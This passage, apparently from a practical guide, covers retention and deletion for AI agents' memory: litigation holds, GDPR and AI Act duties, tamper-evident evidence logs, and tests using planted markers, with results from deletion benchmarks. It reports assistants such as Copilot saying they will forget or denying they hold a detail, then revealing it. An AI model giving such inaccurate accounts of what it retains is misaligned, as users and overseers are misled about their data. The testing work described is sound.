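OpenAI appealed, calling the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. Its duty to keep new data indefinitely ended on September 26, 2025. But in an October 22 update, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to store a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, which the Times still wanted it to keep. The set excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A chat that an American user deleted in May 2025 could therefore still exist in October, although OpenAI would normally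 have removed it by June.

The plaintiffs also asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The magistrate judge instead ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order on January 5, 2026. The sampled conversations took place between December 2022 and November 2024, so they predated the data that OpenAI had to preserve in 2025. They were available because OpenAI had kept them in the ordinary course of business.

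Removing identifying details protects people better than it protects trade secrets. Software can find and delete an account manager's name and phone number, but nothing obvious marks "18%" or the part number beside it as confidential.

The manufacturer could face a hold of its own, for example if the supplier sued it over the leaked discount. In US federal courts, a company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be before anyone files one. If the company then lets its deletion job destroy relevant data that it can't replace, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to order a remedy. The harshest remedies, such as telling the jury to assume the lost data was unfavorable to the company, require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the data. A retention limit set before the dispute is much easier to defend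 than one the company introduced the week after the supplier complained.

EFS could complicate the manufacturer's position. The 30 days of prompts in the manufacturer's cloud account are now its own records, and its lawyers will have to consider them whenever a dispute arises.

A hold can also be invisible to the people using the agent. Microsoft Purview, which companies use to manage and preserve records, can keep memories that a user has deleted from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The buyer might delete Copilot's note about the discount and see an empty list, while a copy remains available to the company's lawyers. Before promising the supplier that the discount will be gone by a certain date, the manufacturer should check whether any preservation policy covers the buyer's account. The promise should also exempt data that the law requires the company to keep.

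### What European law requires

The contract names the supplier's account manager, so the agent's notes contain personal data and come under the GDPR. Article 5 allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose, a principle called storage limitation. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the manufacturer has to choose one and be able to justify it.

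The justification for keeping data depends on the purpose, so two copies of the same phone number can be kept for different lengths of time. The agent needs the number until the order is complete. For several months after that, the security team may need a record that the agent read it. But the manufacturer can't keep the number in a security log for a year and then let the agent use that log to look up phone numbers, because Article 5 also restricts using data for a new, incompatible purpose.

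The GDPR covers personal data, not a company's secrets as such, and it doesn't prohibit a provider from holding data for 30 days. The customer needs a lawful basis and a suitable contract with the provider, and the 30 days must be necessary for the purpose. CX Today's report, which attributes regulated firms' reluctance partly to the GDPR, therefore overstates the law when it says that storing proprietary data violates it. Many firms also have stricter professional secrecy rules or promises to clients, which may well be the real obstacle for a law firm.

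Under Article 17, the account manager can ask the manufacturer to erase their data, and the manufacturer normally has a month to respond. It can refuse to erase records it needs to comply with a legal obligation or for legal claims, but there is no general exception for data stored in logs. If the manufacturer expects a lawsuit about the leaked email, it can keep that email but should still delete the account manager's number from the agent's memory.

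The GDPR can also be a reason to keep logs. Under Article 33, a company must normally notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice should include, where possible, roughly how many people and records the breach affected. A company that had already deleted its agent logs would have trouble estimating either number.

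The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply these systems and the companies that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that have their own EU safety rules.

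An agent that orders parts is unlikely to count as high-risk. A similar agent that the manufacturer used to rank job applicants probably would, since the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. The company would then have to keep that agent's event logs for six months, while the seven-day limit would still apply to the purchasing agent.

The Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but generally not a copy of every document the system reads. For the recruitment agent, a log could record that version 4 of the model ranked application 2291 at a certain time and that a named employee reviewed the result, while the application stayed in the personnel system. The six-month rule is therefore compatible with a short limit on working memory, provided the software writes the event log separately.

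### Separating evidence from working memory

The manufacturer can satisfy most of these requirements by keeping two sets of records. The agent's working memory holds what the agent needs to do its job and expires quickly, while an evidence store holds what people need to investigate the agent and lasts longer. The following procedure sets up the evidence store without undoing the retention limit on working memory.

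**1. Logs can record events without their content.** Each time the agent opens a document or sends something, the software around the model writes a short entry with the time, the session, the person the agent is working for, the document's number and version, and any recipient. A year of these entries would list 7,300 contract readings but contain no text from the contracts.

The entry can also include a fingerprint of whatever the agent sent, computed as HMAC(*K*, text), where *K* is a secret key and HMAC is a standard function that turns the text into a short code. An investigator who later finds a stolen file can compute its fingerprint and check whether the agent sent exactly that text. The key prevents an intruder from guessing a short text, such as "18% discount", and testing each guess against the fingerprint. This check won't detect a leak if the agent reworded the contract.

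The manufacturer should keep full text only where a log entry for the event isn't enough. The entry for the email to the rival, for example, shows that the agent sent it, but not that it mentioned the discount. The manufacturer could keep encrypted, full-text copies of messages to outside companies for 90 days and leave the contracts in the document system. It should remove passwords before saving anything.

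**3. The agent's software should be able to add entries but not read or change them.** If the agent could search the evidence store, it could bring the discount back into its context window months after the working copy had expired. If it could delete entries, an attacker who controlled it could erase the traces. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, a code that changes if the text does, so that editing or removing an entry breaks the chain. The software should regularly copy the latest hash to another system, because an intruder with full control could otherwise rebuild the chain. When old entries expire, the software keeps the last of their hashes as the chain's new starting point.

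**4. Only investigators should have access to the full text of messages.** The engineers who fix the agent can usually work with the event log. Anyone who opens a message's full text should first give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the system should record who opened it. Anthropic's small group of reviewers and tamper-proof access log are a reasonable model.

**5. Give every record an expiry date.** The periods below are suggestions for this manufacturer, except for the 30 days that Anthropic requires.

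| Record | What it contains | Who can open it | When the software deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent memory and checkpoints | Notes, prices and task state | The agent and the buyer | After 7 days or under the task's own lease |
| Event log | Document numbers, times, recipients and fingerprints | Security team and agent engineers | After 1 year |
| Messages to outside companies | Full text | Security team, with a second approval | After 90 days |
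| Prompts and responses kept under EFS | Full text | Automated monitoring; security team, with a second approval | After 30 days |
| Incident file | Copies relevant to one investigation | The investigators | When the case closes, with a review every 90 days |
| Legal hold | Copies relevant to one dispute | Lawyers | When the lawyers release the hold |

**6. The manufacturer should copy the records a legal hold needs instead of stopping all deletion.** When a dispute begins, it should pause the deletion of anything that might be relevant and copy the records the case needs, with their dates and lineage, to a separate store. It can then restart the normal schedule for everything else. This matters especially if one encryption key covers everything that expires on the same date, because keeping that key for one contract would also preserve every other supplier's terms that expire that day. The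 software should encrypt the copies with a new key and destroy the old one once the lawyers have confirmed that nothing is missing. Each hold needs a named owner and a review date, because a forgotten hold would keep the records indefinitely.

Suppose the manufacturer learns on day 21 that a rival knows about its discount. The agent's memory expired two weeks ago. The event log shows that the agent opened contract 4417 at 9:40 on the first Monday and emailed the rival at 10:02. A security manager gets approval to open the email, finds the words "our current 18%", and tells the supplier that afternoon. The manager keeps copies of the email and the two log entries under a legal hold because the supplier may sue.

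If an intruder had copied the event log on day 21 instead, they would have learned which suppliers the manufacturer deals with and how often the agent reads their contracts, but not what anyone pays. A competitor might still find that information useful, so the log needs protection too.

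## Testing whether expired information is really gone

On day 8, someone at the manufacturer could ask the purchasing agent what discount the supplier gives. If the agent says it doesn't know, the seven-day limit may have worked. The agent may also give that answer because its search missed a note that is still in the store, or because the model declined to answer. In either of those cases, an intruder who copied the whole store could still find the discount.

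### Why the agent's own answer is weak evidence

Some controls change only what an agent mentions. ChatGPT users can select "Don't mention this again" for something the assistant has remembered. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the chat, file or email it came from.

An agent can also promise to forget something and then bring it up again. Ohrimenko, who built the DeLLM system, deleted a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it wouldn't retain the fact but mentioned it in a later reply, because the fact was still in the chat history. Asking a model to forget can even improve its recall. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, a small OpenAI model with the full conversation in its context correctly answered 89% of questions about certain facts. After the user asked it to forget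 those facts, it answered 95% correctly, probably because each request repeated the fact.

Correct answers can also mislead a tester, because an agent can guess them. The same model scored 35% on those questions by guessing with no memory. An agent that still answers a third of such questions correctly after deletion may therefore have kept nothing, so the tester needs to compare it with an agent that never had the information.

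In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, had the software write a summary, and then deleted the original message. They put a matched agent through the same steps without showing it the secret. In one set of 200 pairs, a single direct question recovered the exact secret from 68% of the agents that had seen it and from none of the others, so the surviving summaries must have been the source. The 68% rate is a poor guide to commercial products, because these summaries copied the original text word for word.

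The scoring program also missed leaks because it was written for one reply format, while the original instructions asked all three models for another. As a result, two of the models officially scored zero, although their full replies contained 77 and 78 of the 104 secrets in one set.

In another experiment, no complete copy of the secret survived. The researchers stored its three parts in separate records and told the models how to combine them. The models rebuilt the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases, even though searching the store for the whole secret would have found nothing.

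### Secrets that no surviving record states

*MemCut* studied a harder version of this problem, in which ordinary records reveal a secret without containing any confidential-looking part of it. The researchers designed 456 secrets and hid them in 15 invented conversations lasting one to three months, with an average of 2,893 messages each. A language model wrote the dialogue from their design, and the researchers checked every message.

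In one conversation, the user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. The assistant deletes that statement, but four remaining records together reveal the same fact. A contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, a dinner invitation names the officer and his wife, and a staff list gives his job title.

Each secret had about eight such pieces of evidence, and the researchers marked every minimal combination that was enough to work out the secret. Each secret had nearly 16 of these combinations on average. Deleting the right three messages would usually have left every combination incomplete, and no secret needed more than five deletions.

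The test measured what remained in two ways. **Native recovery** is the share of secrets that a model can answer using the memory system's own search. **Residual recovery** is the share that the same model can answer when given, instead of search results, every surviving record that came from the evidence or the original statement. Each question had four options, and the model could decline to answer. It had to choose correctly with the options in two different orders. A model without any memory got none right, so guessing doesn't inflate the results.

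They tested five memory designs with four models. First they deleted the statement of the secret and everything derived from it, which is roughly what inherited expiry does. Native recovery fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, but residual recovery stayed at 85% to 99%. They then had a model choose ten more messages to delete, out of 20 candidates from the system's search, and residual recovery was still 39% to 76%.

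These are the results for one combination, a store that keeps and searches individual messages, with a DeepSeek model:

| What the researchers deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery | Hidden-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| The statement of the secret | 59.9% | 98.2% | 39.1% |
| Ten more messages, ranked by search | 22.6% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| Ten more messages, chosen by the model | 10.3% | 44.3% | 76.7% |

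The hidden-risk share is the part of residual recovery that native recovery misses:

(residual − native) / residual

For the last row, this is (44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3, or 76.7%. Out of 456 secrets, the model correctly answered 47 using the system's own search and 202 using the surviving records. Someone who only questioned the agent would have missed at least 155 secrets that the same model could still work out from those records.

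The cleanup failed mainly because the search didn't find the evidence. With this store and model, on a subset of 144 secrets, deleting all 20 suggested messages instead of ten reduced residual recovery only from 52.1% to 50.7%, while choosing ten from 60 suggestions reduced it to 39.6%. In the example of the officer's wife, the first 20 suggestions included only two of the seven pieces of evidence, because a dinner invitation doesn't resemble a request to forget who owns a firm.

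Residual recovery is a demanding test because the model is given exactly the right records, whereas an intruder would have to pick them out of thousands. But an intruder with a copy of the store has plenty of time to search it and can follow names from one record to the next. *MemCut* can't be used to estimate how often real secrets leave records linked in this way, because every secret in it was designed to do so.

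A model can also infer deleted facts from images that remain. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested systems that delete stored text and found that direct questions recovered fewer than 1% of deleted facts. A model given the related text that remained recovered 18.3%. When given the user's remaining photos, it recovered 12.0%, although Wang and Zhang had removed every photo linked to the deleted fact. With no photos, it recovered none of the 300 facts. In one case, a model worked out a deleted preference for diving in warm water from pictures that included a dive watch and a coral reef. A purchasing agent that reads scanned invoices could leave similar clues.

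### Evidence that expires and evidence that keeps arriving

Expiry by age avoids the search problem, because the deletion job removes the old dinner invitation without having to recognize it as evidence.

A short limit helps considerably if the evidence is spread out over time. In *MemCut*, the median time from a secret's first piece of evidence to its last was 29 days. Under a 30-day limit, nearly all eight pieces could be in the store at once. If they were evenly spaced, a seven-day limit would leave about two at a time. Two are enough to reveal some secrets, but most combinations would be incomplete. *MemCut* didn't test expiry by age, so the effects of these limits are only estimates.

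However, recent evidence remains, and ordinary business keeps producing more. Suppose the agent never reopens the supplier contract but processes an invoice every week. As with the draft order described earlier, anyone who has both an invoice and the supplier's price list can work out the discount. The seven-day limit deletes each invoice just as the next arrives, so the discount is as exposed as if the agent kept reopening the contract.

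To prevent this, the manufacturer could keep the price list away from the agent that processes invoices.

### An audit of five commercial agents

*FORGETMENOT* tested whether users could delete the information commercial agents held about them. In June and July 2026, the researchers set up free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people, each with 83 personal details, including health conditions and family events.

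The researchers supplied these details in two ways. In one condition, the details came up in ordinary conversation, with no request to remember them. In the other, the user pasted an email or document that contained the details and phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with the text. They then deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that required the detail or an urgent request to complete a sentence.

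The table shows the percentage of replies that revealed the correct detail after deletion.

| Agent | Conversation, direct questions | Conversation, indirect prompts | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, indirect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
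| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% |

Some of these replies may have been guesses. An agent could guess a person's relationship status, and the audit doesn't report a comparison with accounts that never received the details. But the researchers chose unusual values, and ChatGPT revealed details that are hard to guess, such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of ChatGPT's 26.7%.

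The 48-hour wait may have been too short. OpenAI says that deletions take time to spread through its systems and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A second round of questions after a month would have shown whether the leaks were temporary.

Copilot's results are the strangest. With its chats deleted but its saved memories still in place, it answered 24.8% of direct questions correctly in the conversation condition and 33.3% in the pasted-text condition. Deleting the saved memories too barely changed the conversation figure, at 23.8%, but reduced the pasted-text figure to 1.9%. Perhaps one deletion hadn't taken effect when the researchers asked the questions, or Microsoft changed the product between the runs. With only two invented people, one failed deletion could account for a large share of the correct answers.

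Gemini's option for deleting saved memories was unavailable, so the researchers could delete only its chats. Its 0% result therefore comes from a different deletion procedure than the one used for the other agents.

The audit is good evidence that some agents still had personal details two days after users deleted everything they could. It is too small to rank the five products. It also tested consumer accounts, so the manufacturer can't apply these percentages to its own purchasing agent.

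### A test with planted markers

The manufacturer can test its own agent with markers, invented details that appear nowhere else. It could write contracts with fictional suppliers, each containing a reference such as "marten-4482-QX" and a discount such as 17.35%. The reference is easy to search for. The discount tests whether a figure survives when the agent summarizes its notes, and 17.35% is much harder to guess than 18%. For a few suppliers, no document should state the discount, so anyone would have to work it out from an invoice and a price list.

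Each route by which information reaches the agent needs its own markers. If one marker appears only in an uploaded file and another only in a web search, whichever turns up later shows which route's information was kept. The tester should also create similar markers that the agent never sees. If the agent answers correctly about those, it is guessing or the test has a mistake.

On day 1, before anything expires, the tester checks that the test works by asking the agent about the markers and searching the stores for them. If these checks miss many markers that are known to be there, finding none on day 8 will be weak evidence that they are gone.

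The markers should expire normally from day 1 to day 8, because deleting them by hand would test a different process. The agent should keep working and writing summaries as usual. If the manufacturer uses sliding expiry, the agent should also use some of the markers every day, to check that the maximum age takes effect.

On day 8, the tester should question the agent using a copy of the memory store and turn off the saving of new memories, because the test itself can put a marker back into memory. Saleh and colleagues looked at 76 cases in which one model had revealed a deleted secret. In a new session, the model revealed the secret again in 64 of them, and in all 76 when the software had saved the recovered secret to memory.

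The questions should include ordinary tasks as well as direct requests. In the *FORGETMENOT* audit, Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly but gave it in response to an indirect prompt. No question should contain the marker the tester is looking for. The tester should save the full replies and search them for the marker, rather than rely on a program that expects replies in a particular format.

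To measure residual recovery, the tester then collects all the remaining records about a fictional supplier, gives them to a model and asks it to work out the discount.

On day 8, the tester searches the stores in the inventory made earlier, including summaries, logs, checkpoints and history tables. Ordinary searches often skip soft-deleted items, so they aren't enough. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tested whether memory systems carry out commands to forget by checking their top ten search results. That is a good test of what an agent will retrieve, but a system could pass it while the text is still on disk, so the manufacturer's tester should search the raw files too.

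Yang found that memory systems without help from a language model passed at most 5% of the cases in which an identifier appeared with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, and none in which a name appeared in another script. The tester should therefore also search for "Marten 4482 QX", "marten4482qx" and common encodings such as base64. Encrypted files need a different check, like the one in the Linera experiment, which gave a simulated attacker every file and all the current keys.

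On day 8, the tester should restore a backup to an isolated system. Under the 35-day backup window assumed earlier, this backup will still contain the markers, so the tester should check that expiry is switched on there and removes them again. The tester should restore a backup again on day 44, by which time no available backup should contain the markers.

After the providers' own deletion deadlines pass, the tester checks for outside copies by using the manufacturer's account to list uploaded files, saved sessions and stored responses at the model provider. For outside tools, the manufacturer may have to ask each company what it still has.

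| What the tester sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent reveals the marker and the original note is still there | The deletion job failed, or someone pinned or renewed the note |
| The original note is gone but a summary contains the marker | The summary got a new retention period |
| The agent reveals nothing but the marker is in the raw files | Soft deletion, a history table or unused file space |
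| The agent reveals the marker but the searches find nothing | The inventory lacks a store, or the search missed a different spelling |
| A model works out a discount that no record states | Related records have survived |
| Old markers return after a restore | Expiry is off in the restored database |
| The agent also knows markers that nobody planted | The questions give away the answers, or the test accounts got mixed up |

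### How many markers are enough

A single recovered marker proves that something has survived. A clean result proves less, and how much less depends on the number of markers.

Suppose a share *p* of markers survives and the test catches every survivor. The chance that *n* independent markers all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

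*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Markers planted, none recovered | 95% upper bound on the share that survives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 60 clean markers, the manufacturer can be reasonably confident that no more than about 5% survive. But for an agent that reads 20 contracts a day, 5% is one contract a day. For important secrets, 300 markers would be a better target, since the limit drops to about 1% if all of them are clean. A script can create the documents. Wang and Zhang report a slightly higher limit of 1.3% for their 300 clean results because they used a two-sided interval.

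The bound also rises if the test misses some surviving markers. If the checks on day 1 find only 80% of the markers known to be present, the bound for 60 markers rises from 4.9% to about 6% (4.9% / 0.8).

The formula requires the markers to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Sixty markers in one contract might all end up in the same summary and survive or disappear together, and markers that expire on the same night test only that night's deletion job. If the job fails one night in 30, a one-night test has a 97% chance of missing the problem, however many markers it uses. The manufacturer would have to test on 89 nights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

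It therefore makes sense to plant a few markers every day, in different sessions and for different employees, and to check automatically for those that should have expired. This would also catch problems that begin after a software update. If a marker survives, the manufacturer should fix the cause and start a new count with new markers, instead of averaging the failure into the earlier results.

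### What an outsider cannot verify

The manufacturer can search its own disks but not its model provider's. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations and for chats already separated from the user's account. A user who looks for the chat on day 31 won't find it, whether or not OpenAI has erased it. The *FORGETMENOT* audit has the same limitation. Its researchers could show that ChatGPT still had access to some details, but they couldn't tell from Claude's 0.6% what was left on Anthropic's servers.

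The supplier knows even less about the manufacturer's systems. It could ask for the marker results, or for an independent auditor to inspect the stores, the backups and the key management. The auditor could find forgotten copies and badly configured deletion jobs, but couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden copy.

The supplier can also plant its own marker, such as a contact email address that appears only in this manufacturer's contract. If a stranger writes to that address, the supplier knows that a copy has leaked and which customer it came from. A lack of such emails doesn't prove that the contract is secure, because a thief may not have used the address.

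Test results also go out of date. *FORGETMENOT* excluded Meta AI and Perplexity because both dropped their long-term memory features during the study. The manufacturer should repeat the full test whenever it changes its model, memory software or provider, and tell the supplier which version each result applies to.
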